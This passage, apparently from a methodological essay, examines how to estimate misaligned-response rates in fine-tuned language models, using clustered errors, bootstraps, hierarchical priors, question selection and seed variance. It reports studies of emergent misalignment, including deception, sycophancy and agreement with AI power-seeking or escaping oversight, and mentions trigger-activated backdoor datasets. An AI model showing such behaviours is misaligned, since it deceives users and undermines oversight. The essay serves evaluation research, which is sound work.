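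The laboratory can also resample whole questions. It draws eight questions with replacement from the original eight, keeps all 100 answers to each, computes the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The gender-roles question appears once on average. In 34% of resamples it doesn't appear, and the rate is 0%. If it appears three times, the rate is 9%. The middle 95% of resamples runs from 0% to 9%. A lower end of 0% is odd, since the laboratory has seen the model misbehave, but another eight questions might easily have shown no misbehavior.

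*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misaligned-response rate of 5.25%, with an interval from 0% to 15.25%, for a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Misaligned answers tend to be concentrated on a few questions, so the uneven case is more realistic than the even one.

### Several training runs on the same questions

When five runs of one recipe get the same questions, runs and questions are crossed, because every run meets every question. We can split each probability into an average, a shift for the run, a shift for the question, and an interaction, which allows one run to be unusually bad on one particular question. If the shifts are independent, their variances add. With $R$ runs,

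$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{RQ}^2}{RP} + \frac{W}{RPK}.$$

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses this type of decomposition for test items, instruction wordings and repeated answers. It separates these random components, which average out as a study grows, from fixed choices such as the scoring method, whose effects remain.

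The question term is not divided by the number of runs, because all five runs use the same sample of questions. Which terms belong in the formula depends on the claim. The table uses invented standard deviations of 1 point between runs, 5 between questions and 2 for their interaction, with 8 questions and 100 answers to each.

| Claim about | Terms that count | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
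| This model, these questions | $W$ | 0.6 | – |
| This model, questions of this kind | $\sigma_Q^2,\ \sigma_{RQ}^2,\ W$ | 2.0 | – |
| The recipe, these questions | $\sigma_R^2,\ \sigma_{RQ}^2,\ W$ | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| The recipe, questions of this kind | all four | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Training four more models cuts the standard error for the recipe on these eight questions by more than half, but barely reduces the standard error for questions in general. Spreading the same 4,000 answers over 40 questions, with 20 answers per question from each run, would bring the latter down to just under one point. These figures assume that we know the four variances, but we can't estimate $\sigma_R^2$ from a single run.

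Giving every model the same prompts (crossing) helps when comparing models, because a hard question is hard for both and its shift largely cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. It uses a design effect to widen the uncertainty on comparisons between groups of prompts, but not on comparisons between models, where the adjustment would go in the wrong direction. It also warns against computing the design effect from both groups pooled together, because a real difference between the groups is then counted as correlation between answers to the same prompt. In one comparison, pooling raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

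### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Clustered standard errors need no assumption about the shape of the variation. Subtract the overall rate from every answer's 0 or 1, add up the results within each question, square the eight sums, and add them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_q \Big(\sum_k (y_{qk} - \hat\theta)\Big)^2}$$

The deviations of a question's answers mostly cancel in the sum if the answers vary independently, but the sum is large if they deviate in the same direction. In the lopsided example, the sums are 21 for the gender-roles question and −3 for each of the others, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* were three times the naive ones.

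The standard error of 2.8 is below the 3.0 that we got from the question averages because the plain formula underestimates it when there are few groups. Multiplying by $\sqrt{8/7}$ corrects this case but doesn't solve every problem with having few groups. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups and says that with 11 to 20 groups, still more than the eight here, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8 to 12% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.36, the value from Student's t distribution for eight groups, gives an interval of −4% to 10%, which is wide enough to reflect how little the laboratory knows. With the even spread, all eight sums are zero, so the formula fails and gives a standard error of zero.

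For crossed data, analysts can cluster in two directions by adding the variance clustered by question to the variance clustered by run, then subtracting the part that both include. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) clusters by question and by person in its analysis of models that answered 116 survey questions as up to 2,700 invented people. The large effects held up under this clustering, but several small effects of race and age did not.

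The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions as described above, is easier to apply to unusual statistics, and the *evalci* library has a function for it. But it can only reuse the questions in the sample. Eight questions allow just 6,435 different resamples, and in the lopsided case each gives a rate that is a multiple of 3%, so running 20,000 replicates adds nothing. The even spread again gives an interval of zero width.

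In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, then replaced five of its attention heads, small components of the network, with the original model's. The misaligned-response rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%. They resampled prompts, keeping all 16 answers to each, and got an interval of 5.6 to 27.1 points for the fall. Resampling prompts was the right choice, but there were only nine of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 16-point fall is large enough that a somewhat wider interval would still exclude zero, which would not be true of a fall of two or three points.

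### Models of how questions differ

The other tools describe the variation between questions with a probability distribution. The beta-binomial model is the simplest. It assumes that each question's probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the answers are then coin tosses at that probability:

$$p_q \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \theta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

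The variance of the count on one question is $K\theta(1-\theta)[1+(K-1)\rho]$, where the factor in brackets is the same design effect as before. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends this model over the common shortcut of putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula.

In the lopsided example, matching $\theta = 0.03$ and $\rho = 0.23$ gives roughly $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3.2$. The resulting curve is concentrated near zero with a long tail, and it puts almost 60% of questions below one misaligned answer in a thousand. Under this curve, a ninth question would have about a 70% chance of drawing no misaligned answers in 100 tries. That prediction is much more useful than the 3% average alone, but we fitted the curve to only eight questions, seven of which drew no misaligned answers.

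Mixed-effects logistic regression does the same job on the scale of log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and extends easily to runs:

$$\log\frac{p_{rq}}{1-p_{rq}} = \mu + u_r + v_q, \qquad u_r \sim N(0,\tau_R^2), \quad v_q \sim N(0,\tau_Q^2)$$

The shifts $u_r$ and $v_q$ are random intercepts. The right-hand side can also include a term for the interaction or for a control model. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) fits a similar model to emails between trading agents, with random intercepts for each competition and for each sender within it. It computes intervals from the shape of the likelihood. These are more reliable than "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" when the outcome is rare and there are few groups. When that calculation fails to converge, which is most likely where the data are sparsest, it uses the cruder interval instead.

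A fitted $\mu$ describes a typical question, so converting it directly into a percentage understates the average misaligned-response rate. If $\mu = -6$ and $\tau_Q = 2.5$, the median question has a rate of 0.25%, but the average over questions is about 2.6%, ten times higher.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that random intercepts and clustered standard errors agree when the correlation within groups follows the pattern that the random-intercept model assumes, and suggests treating disagreement between them as a diagnostic. Disagreement is likely when misbehaviour is rare, since a normal distribution of log-odds fits poorly when seven questions have a misaligned-answer rate of zero and one has a rate of 24%.

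If a regression has a separate, unconstrained coefficient for each question, the estimate for any question with no misaligned answers also diverges to minus infinity. Random intercepts avoid this by treating the coefficients as draws from a common distribution. With few groups, however, the estimate of $\tau_Q$ is unreliable and can be zero, which gives the naive interval again. If no question produced a misaligned answer, $\mu$ has no finite estimate either. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers for these eight questions, but that bound doesn't apply to other questions. By the same reasoning, finding no misaligned answers on any of the eight is compatible with up to 31% of the questions in the pool being ones that would have produced them.

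### What priors do when groups are few

A Bayesian hierarchical model adds prior distributions for $\mu$ and the spreads, and gives a posterior distribution for every quantity. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Its main feature is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the others, most strongly when the group has little data.

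With the beta curve from the lopsided example as the prior for each question, a question with 0 misaligned answers in 100 gets an estimate of 0.1% instead of an impossible rate of exactly zero. The estimate for the gender-roles question barely changes, to 23.3%. Priors without pooling can distort estimates of low rates. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives each item its own prior and calculates intervals with a simple formula. If that prior is uniform from 0 to 1, the estimate for each of the laboratory's questions with no misaligned answers rises to almost 1%, and the prior alone raises the overall estimate from 3% to 3.9%.

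The hierarchy matters little when data are plentiful, as an example from Luettgau and colleagues shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with one answer counted per item. The hierarchical model's 95% interval for coding is 44% to 49%, and the textbook formula gives almost the same. The benefit of the hierarchy is clearer on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed, and a beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a plain binomial one.

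A laboratory can't simply copy their priors for misaligned answers. They give the overall log-odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on rates between about 12% and 88%, and only about 1 in 4,000 on rates of 3% or less. With 24 misaligned answers in 800, that prior would raise the estimate from 3% to 3.4% even in an ungrouped model, and by more in a model with large differences between questions. They use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 for the spread between benchmarks. If a laboratory used it for the spread between questions, it would nearly rule out one question having a rate of 24% when the average is 3%. (Their scale for individual GAIA tasks is looser, at 0.5.) They advise simulating data from the prior before fitting, which would expose both problems. A prior for $\mu$ with mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5 covers rates from about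 0.1% to 26%, a more sensible range here.

A prior does not replace data from more training runs. With one run, the posterior for $\tau_R$ is the same as the prior, so the analyst's assumption about variation between runs determines the width of an interval for the recipe. Including the run term is still better than leaving it out, provided that the paper reports the prior and shows how the interval changes under other priors.

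I am more wary of their proposal to treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. For example, an interval of 0.5% to 4% lies inside one of 0% to 9%, but the true rates could still be far apart.

Software is now available for most of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* package fits hierarchical models to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the approaches and finds that the cluster bootstrap's estimates shift a lot as the amount of data changes, while a hierarchical model's estimates of one effect were four times less sensitive to such changes. That comparison accompanies the HiBayES package, so an independent test would be more persuasive. The evalstats library, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust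 the Results* (2026), uses non-Bayesian methods for small samples. Its developers acknowledge that one of the intervals they recommend is evidence in favor of Bayesian methods, and they have not yet reported validating their intervals for repeated runs.

### A published analysis, step by step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give one of the fullest grouped analyses of emergent misalignment in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. Instead of fine-tuning a model, they placed eight examples of harmful advice in the prompt and then asked an unrelated question, so their results concern misalignment from context. Their data still have the same structure as data from a crossed fine-tuning study, with sets of examples in place of training runs.

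The experiment tested whether the same harmful text causes more misaligned answers as a pattern to continue than as information to consult. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received the harmful answers as an assistant's earlier replies in the demonstration condition and as excerpts from documents in the document condition. The experiment used ten non-overlapping sets of eight examples about risky finance and ten more about extreme sports. The model answered 64 questions once with each set in each condition, giving 640 answers per condition and topic. A judge model applied the usual alignment cutoff of 30, and incoherent answers stayed in the denominator as not misaligned.

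For finance, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after training on demonstrations and 0.6% after training on documents, a gap of 30.0 points. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 26 to 34 points. Liu and colleagues instead resampled the 64 questions and, separately, the ten example sets, and recomputed the gap 20,000 times. This two-way bootstrap gave an interval of 19.8 to 41.1 points, about three times as wide. The variance is almost nine times larger, even though each question was paired with each example set at most once per condition.

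They also ran a sign-flip test. For each example set they averaged the gap over the 64 questions, which gave ten positive numbers between 11 and 41 points. If the framing made no difference, the labels "demonstration" and "document" could be swapped within a set, so each number could equally well have had the opposite sign. Of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to assign the signs, only two, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the result, so the p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195. Ten sets cannot produce a smaller p-value, and much smaller gaps would have given the same one as long as all were positive. This limit matters more in fine-tuning, where a laboratory that trains five pairs of suspect and control models cannot get a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, with this test, however large the effect.

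Some of the 64 questions were too similar to treat as independent. Liu and colleagues dropped every question that touched on money, physical risk, health, crime or a person in crisis, which left 35. They then sorted these into 16 families of similar questions, using only the wording, and gave each family equal weight. The finance gap was 27.4 points (interval 14.9 to 41.4) with separate questions and 27.9 points (13.1 to 45.4) with families. The sports interval became slightly narrower, so grouping similar questions doesn't always widen an interval. The sorting depends on judgement, and they published their partition so that others can dispute it.

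They too had trouble with cells that had no misaligned answers. For 80 finance answers in which human raters found no misalignment, resampling questions gave an interval from 0% to 0%. For some other cells with no misaligned answers, they report Wilson intervals, such as an upper limit of 3.5% for 0 out of 105. Those 105 answers came from 35 questions and three example sets, but the Wilson formula treats them as independent, so 3.5% is too low an upper limit for questions of this kind.

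The tests are harder to reconcile when there are few groups. An experiment on Grok 4.1, xAI's model, sorted the questions into seven groups and measured the effect of an instruction to continue the harmful pattern when the harmful text was in the assistant's own past replies and when it was in a tool's output. The effect was 34.3 points larger for the assistant's replies, with a bootstrap interval of 14.3 to 61.0, but the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.094 after correction for three comparisons. The paper reports the effect size and its interval without claiming significance.

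One of their low-rate results resembles the laboratory's situation. When a search system retrieved a mixture of harmful and safe finance documents and the prompt told the model to follow their style, 7 of 154 coherent answers (4.5%) were misaligned, compared with none of 220 when the prompt presented the documents as neutral evidence. The seven answers came from four questions. The bootstrap interval for the paired gap, 0.5 to 8.3 percentage points, excludes zero, but the corrected sign-flip p-value is 0.252. Questions with no difference don't affect a sign-flip test, so if only four questions show any difference, the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/16, or 0.125, even before correction. Liu and colleagues call the effect "small and suggestive rather than decisive".

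Suppose the invented laboratory had also asked a control model its eight questions and seen no misaligned answers. If the fine-tuned model gave three misaligned answers to every question, all eight differences are positive, and the sign-flip p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. If it gave all 24 to the gender-roles question, only one difference isn't zero, and the p-value is 1. Yet 24 misaligned answers in 100 against none in 100 is very strong evidence that the two models answer that question differently.

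## Experiments that change the evaluation questions

Every misaligned-response rate depends on which questions researchers choose to ask. If the gender-roles question produced all 24 of the laboratory's misaligned answers, dropping it would have cut the measured rate from 3% to zero without any change in the model. Several groups have now varied the questions while keeping the models the same.

### The original eight questions

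Most studies of emergent misalignment use the eight open-ended questions from the first paper. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked these questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. Betley and colleagues had also pre-registered 48 questions, fixing that list before running the test. About 20% of answers were misaligned on the eight questions, compared with 6% on the 48 pre-registered ones.

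Choosing questions by their results raises the reported rate partly because some questions elicit misaligned answers more often than others. Suppose the invented laboratory had started with 48 questions, asked each one 100 times, and found misaligned answers only on the eight it published. Its rate over all 48 would be 24 out of 4,800, or 0.5%. The published 3% would be correct for the eight questions, and new answers to them would give a similar rate. But 3% is six times the rate on the full list.

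Luck raises the measured rate further. Suppose instead that all 48 questions had the same true rate of 3%, and the laboratory tried each one ten times before choosing. About 13 questions would give at least one misaligned answer. The eight questions with the most misaligned answers would have a combined rate of about 12%, four times the true rate. The laboratory can remove this part of the inflation by asking the chosen questions again and counting only the new answers.

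Later studies used the same eight questions on newly trained models, so luck in the original selection can't inflate their results. But the selection can still inflate them to the extent that the questions that drew misaligned answers from GPT-4o also draw them from other models. A standard error clustered by question doesn't correct for this, because it treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool.

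The eight questions are still useful for testing whether fine-tuning had any effect, because questions that show a larger effect require fewer answers to detect it. If a comparison model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, it takes about 210 independent answers per model to detect a rise to 6%, but only about 40 to detect a rise to 20%. However, the resulting percentage is not an estimate of how often the model gives misaligned answers to questions in general.

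### How much questions differ

Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of questions: 24 prompts from the original study, 320 from a benchmark of harmful behaviour, and 1,414 ordinary user questions, which they got by asking three language models what people commonly ask. They generated 50 or 100 answers to each question. A judge scored each answer for harmlessness from 0 to 100.

For Qwen2.5-32B models trained on risky financial advice, the average harmlessness score was about 68 on a sample of 200 ordinary user questions, 48 on the original prompts and 22 on the harm benchmark. On a separate score for alignment with human values, the ordinary questions scored slightly lower than the original prompts (34 against 38), so even the ranking of the question sets depends on which quality the judge scores.

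These differences between questions are partly predictable before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the model, Zhang and colleagues recorded its internal activity as it read each question and reduced this activity to 150 numbers by measuring it along random directions. A regression on those numbers explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores across questions left out of the fitting. Chance variation in the answers could not have been predicted before fine-tuning, so it can't be the only cause of the differences.

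The rest of the variation seems to depend partly on the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model on different narrow datasets gave different scores on individual questions. If the starting model alone determined the scores, they would have been nearly the same. A list of questions that works well for detecting the effects of training on insecure code may therefore work less well for training on bad financial advice.

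They also asked whether fine-tuned models answer badly the same questions that the pretrained model (the version before any instruction or safety training) answered badly. On the 320 harm questions, the correlation averaged 0.30 and was significant at the 1% level for six of seven fine-tuned models. On the 24 original prompts, it averaged 0.28 but was not significant for any of 16 models. A correlation must reach about 0.51 to be significant at that level with 24 questions, but only 0.14 with 320.

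A small set of questions can also make one training method look better than another when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues trained the financial-advice model with many learning schedules (rules for how the training step size changes over time), hoping to find a schedule that learned the task equally well and caused less misalignment. They compared every pair of runs in which one run both learned the training data better and scored as more harmless, and recorded the largest gap in harmlessness.

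| Number of questions | Largest gap, ordinary user questions (points) | Largest gap, harm benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | – |
| 320 | – | 2.1 |

When Zhang and colleagues used 24 questions, one schedule appeared to be up to 19 points safer than another. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared with 200 or more questions, and they concluded that none of the schedules had found a meaningfully better solution. When they asked each of the original 24 questions 100 times, the largest gap was 17 points.

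All the runs answered the same questions, so the gaps between runs arise because each run happens to do badly on particular questions. These differences average out only as the number of questions grows. Taking the largest gap among many pairs of runs exaggerates the problem, as does choosing the worst eight of 48 questions, because both select extreme results.

Misaligned answers can also cluster by subject. In a Georgia Tech class project, students collected 15 answers to each of the 48 pre-registered questions and calculated a separate 95% bootstrap interval for every category of question. After they told the judge to ignore answers that only copied the style of the training data, models trained on the finance and fiction datasets showed traces of emergent misalignment in some categories and none in others. The students took this as a sign that the "evil persona" is inconsistent, since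 a general change of personality should affect every category. The evidence for any one category is thin, though. A category with seven questions has 105 answers, and its interval is reliable only if the bootstrap resampled whole questions and the seven are typical of their category.

### Eight questions against eight behaviours

Domingues and colleagues made the largest comparison of question sets so far, using a benchmark they call EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, once on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. Four of the eight were the latest suitable releases from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other four were earlier Qwen and Gemma models that added a range of sizes. Seven datasets contain bad answers about cars, careers, education, finance, law, medicine or science. The other six contain insecure code,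 wrong mathematics, political opinions, and answers that are deliberately evil, sycophantic or made up.

The evaluation uses 3,202 items from established benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Each discrimination item describes an ambiguous scene involving people from different social groups, followed by a question that invites a stereotype. The right answer is that the scene doesn't give enough information to tell. The deception items pressure the model to deny a fact it has just been told is true. The anti-human items present a view in favour of AI systems gaining power or escaping human oversight, and the model has to say whether it agrees.

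Each behaviour has its own scoring instructions, so the judge never has to decide whether an answer is misaligned in a general sense. At ten answers per item, each fine-tuned model could be asked for up to 32,020 answers.

Domingues and colleagues removed every item on a subject that appeared in the training data, because a model trained on insecure code that then writes malware is only doing what it learned to do. GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 subject categories, and the researchers checked all the labels by hand. For the insecure-code models, 98.4% of the items remained, but only 49.8% remained for the models trained to hallucinate, because their training data covered almost every subject. The researchers left a behaviour out of a dataset's results if fewer than 100 of the items for that behaviour remained.

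Each fine-tuned model gets a profile of eight numbers, one headroom-normalised shift for each behaviour. Domingues and colleagues then asked the same 104 models the original eight questions and an extended set of 56, using the same judges and alignment cutoff. All three tests used the same fine-tuned models, so differences between training runs can't explain why their results differ.

The short tests measured the overall size of the change fairly well. A model's average shift over the eight behaviours had a rank correlation of 0.84 with its rate on the eight questions and 0.90 with its rate on the 56 questions. Pairs of models with the same eight-question rate typically differed by 0.041 in average shift, and other pairs by 0.243. Resampling the items for a single model produced differences of about 0.009, so models with the same rate differed by more than sampling noise would explain.

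They were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. The rate from the usual eight questions left 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained, and using 56 questions reduced this only to 35.8%. The eight-question rate explained 76 to 79% of the variation in abusive content, hallucination and anti-human sentiment, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception, which was the behaviour that changed most for nine of the 13 datasets.

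Domingues and colleagues treat two models' rates on the eight questions as similar if they are within five percentage points. Among the 1,317 pairs that met this criterion, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Five points is a wide margin in a field where a rate of 3% can be a paper's main result, so some of these pairs may have differed on the eight questions too.

Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misaligned-response rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 but raised the deception score by 0.31. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions because a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to them, but here the same kind of training had no measured effect on the answers. If the researchers used ten answers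 per question, as in the rest of the benchmark, the 0.00 for insecure code comes from about 640 answers, and by the rule of three the average rate was probably below about 0.5%.

The 0.18 still calls for some caution, because part of the discrimination effect may come from training on code of any kind. Insecure code is the only one of the 13 datasets without a control that uses the same prompts, and one model fine-tuned on secure code also became substantially more misaligned. The eight questions are still an incomplete test, because the change did not show up in the answers to them, whatever its cause.

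The eight questions and the behaviour profile also ranked some datasets differently by how much damage they did, with the order reversed in 21% of all pairs. The sycophancy and hallucination datasets caused almost the same average shift (0.33 and 0.31), but their eight-question rates were 0.17 and 0.08. Incorrect financial advice had a slightly higher rate than either, at 0.18, even though its average shift was less than half as large.

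One reason for these disagreements is that a single number can't fully describe eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues tested how closely the behaviours vary together after removing average differences between datasets. One shared dimension, roughly "how much misalignment", accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation, and a second, mostly deception, added 9.8%. Even an ideal single score would therefore miss about a fifth of the variation in this analysis. The 40.5% missed by the eight questions comes from a different calculation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, some of that loss probably comes from using one number and some from using those particular questions.

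The gap between the two approaches was smaller for badly misaligned models. Five models with eight-question rates between 0.45 and 0.48 had similar profiles, perhaps because a model that misbehaves in almost half its answers can be less selective about when it does so. Profiles differed most among models with lower rates, which made up most of the 104.

Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is flawed because they never asked the original models the eight or the 56 questions. They therefore compared an absolute rate after fine-tuning with a change caused by fine-tuning. If some of the original models already answered a few of the eight questions badly, their rates after fine-tuning would overstate its effect. This probably matters little, because the unmodified Qwen model that Kaczér and colleagues tested almost never gave misaligned answers to versions of the same questions.

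### Longer prompts

Measured misalignment can depend on a question's length as well as its subject. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why earlier studies disagreed about whether interleaving, or mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data, prevents emergent misalignment. Using experiments on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, it traces much of the disagreement to the evaluation. The standard questions are short, and longer prompts substantially shifted the measured misalignment at both model sizes.

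Two groups could therefore train identical models and disagree about whether interleaving had protected the models, only because one group asked longer questions. This is a serious problem for research on defences, which can look better or worse than they are if the evaluation uses only short prompts. People also often give chatbots long explanations or whole documents, so rates measured on one-line questions may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

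The requested answer format also affects the rate of misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the plain version of the original questions almost always gave more misaligned answers than versions that asked for a particular format. When it does, the average over all versions is lower than the rate for the plain questions, even though the subject matter is the same.

### What a fixed list can establish and what a longer one doesn't repair

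A fixed list of questions is good for comparing models, because much of the effect of a hard question cancels in the difference between their rates. For its main results, EMERGE compares each fine-tuned model with its original on the same questions. If researchers fix the list before seeing any answers, readers can also trust that they didn't choose the questions to produce a high rate.

A longer list of questions helps if the questions differ from one another. Schreiber and Goldstein built their 240 unfinished sentences by writing a few by hand, having a language model generate variations, and selecting 30 for each of eight categories. This produces many prompts with little effort, but variations on one sentence will tend to get similar responses. The same applies to the 24 prompts that Kaczér and colleagues used, which are eight questions in three formats each.

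EMERGE has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its 402 anti-human items come from six groups of 67 statements, all from one source and each presented in one of three fixed templates. Another 132 items, about sycophancy, start with different questions but all end with the same challenge, in which the user doubts the model's answer and asks if it is sure.

If results on two statements from the same anti-human group have a correlation of 0.05, then with 67 statements per group the design effect is $1 + 66 \times 0.05 = 4.3$, and the 402 items give about as much information as 93 independent ones. Domingues and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling items one at a time, which treats all 402 as independent, so their intervals are probably too narrow. They could instead resample whole families of similar questions, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment on harmful examples in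 the prompt.

A long list of questions can also be unbalanced. About three quarters of EMERGE's weapons items come from a single benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Its sycophancy score averages three groups of items. The shift was 0.25 when the user stated a political affiliation, 0.13 when the user asserted a wrong answer, and 0.005 when the user asked if the model was sure. With more political questions, the benchmark would have measured more sycophancy in the same models.

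The overall score depends on the list of behaviours in the same way. Domingues and colleagues had removed different items for different datasets. To check the effect of this, they recalculated their scores using only the items that had survived for every dataset that kept the behaviour. Too few weapons, sycophancy and hallucination items survived, so the new scores covered five behaviours instead of eight. The score for Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible model, rose from 0.565 to about 0.624. The order of the models hardly changed, so a ranking can be fairly robust to the choice of questions even when individual scores change.

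In Schreiber and Goldstein's attempt to reproduce the original result, training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its misalignment by 13.4 points on their 240 sentences, 19.5 points on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions) and 23.1 points on a test of deception. The increase on all three tests makes it more believable that the training had a broad effect. But the size of each increase depends on what the test covers, so none of the three numbers measures the effect in general.

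Increasing the number of questions doesn't determine which population they should represent. Zhang and colleagues' 1,414 questions are the closest to ordinary use, but language models wrote them to resemble what people ask. Most of EMERGE's items are designed to tempt or pressure the model. Before any fine-tuning, the eight models gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of the deception items, so a rate from this benchmark can't be compared with a rate of 3% on questions about boredom or gender roles. A company that wanted to know how often its customers would see misaligned answers would do better to sample real requests.

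Even a large, well-balanced list of questions can miss a model that misbehaves only under particular conditions. Domingues and colleagues collected 49 dataset files from earlier research, six of which show their effect only when a trigger, such as a date or a list of numbers, is placed before the question. They left these six files out of their main experiment. A model trained on one of them might answer all 3,202 items harmlessly without the trigger, and sampling a thousand answers to each item would then reveal no more than sampling ten.

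## Experiments that repeat the training run

Domingues and colleagues asked 104 fine-tuned models thousands of questions but trained each model only once. Asking more questions would measure those models more precisely, but it would not show what a second training run on the same data would have produced. A few groups have repeated the training, changing only the random seed.

### What a new seed changes

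Most of these studies fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Researchers freeze the model's original weights and train a small add-on, the adapter, which consists of two thin matrices for each layer it modifies. Usually one matrix starts as zeros and the other as random numbers, so the seed fixes the adapter's starting point. It also fixes the order in which the model sees the examples and, if the recipe uses dropout, which parts of the adapter the software switches off at each step. The examples stay the same. (A seed can control the random draws that produce the answers too, but sampling a hundred answers to each question already measures that variation.)

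Even seemingly trivial changes like these can alter many individual answers. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a paper on a competition entry fine-tuned with a form of LoRA, two runs with different seeds both had an error rate of 3.9% on 1,000 test items but disagreed on 17 of them. The error rate had also fallen from 4.9% to 3.5% as the competitors added training examples. With three new seeds, the average error rate stayed at about 4% regardless of the number of examples, so the apparent benefit of more data was variation between seeds.

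The spread between training runs seems to depend little on which source of randomness the seed changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in final loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) for small language models trained from scratch, five for each option. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had added up independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Training seems to amplify any small early difference, so a laboratory that fixes the adapter's starting point but shuffles the data should expect almost the full spread.

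If the hypothetical laboratory sampled 80,000 answers from its model instead of 800, it would know that model's rate of misaligned answers on the eight questions to within about 0.1 percentage points. But another training run with the same recipe could still produce a model with a rate of 1% or 6%.

### How far runs of one recipe can drift apart

The spread between runs is sometimes large. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Scores from three seeds spanned 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change they tried to the data or the recipe. Every run reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length, but the share of answers missing the final line that the scorer looks for ranged from 3% to 41%. If a misaligned-response rate varied that much, a laboratory that trained only the 3% run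 would not know that a 41% run was possible.

Safety scores vary less in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds each, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a rate of 0.73 and another 0.82. Sampling noise explains part of this gap. A rate near 0.78 on 440 requests has a binomial standard error of 0.02, so five measurements of a single model would typically span about 0.05. All the fine-tuned models were substantially more harmful than the originals, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

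The spread between training runs depends heavily on the task, so an estimate from one task may not apply to another. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the variance in accuracy over five seeds on standard language benchmarks. It was 18.22 on one task and 0.07 on another, or standard deviations of about 4.3 and 0.3 points.

Runs may also fall into distinct groups instead of scattering around an average. For example, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned vision models with five seeds, which changed only the order of the training data, and ran three tests on unfamiliar kinds of images. In the two best set-ups, most seeds did well on all three tests, but one or two did much worse on all three. If a recipe produced a misaligned model one time in five, three runs would produce no misaligned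 model about half the time.

### Thirteen models, two seeds

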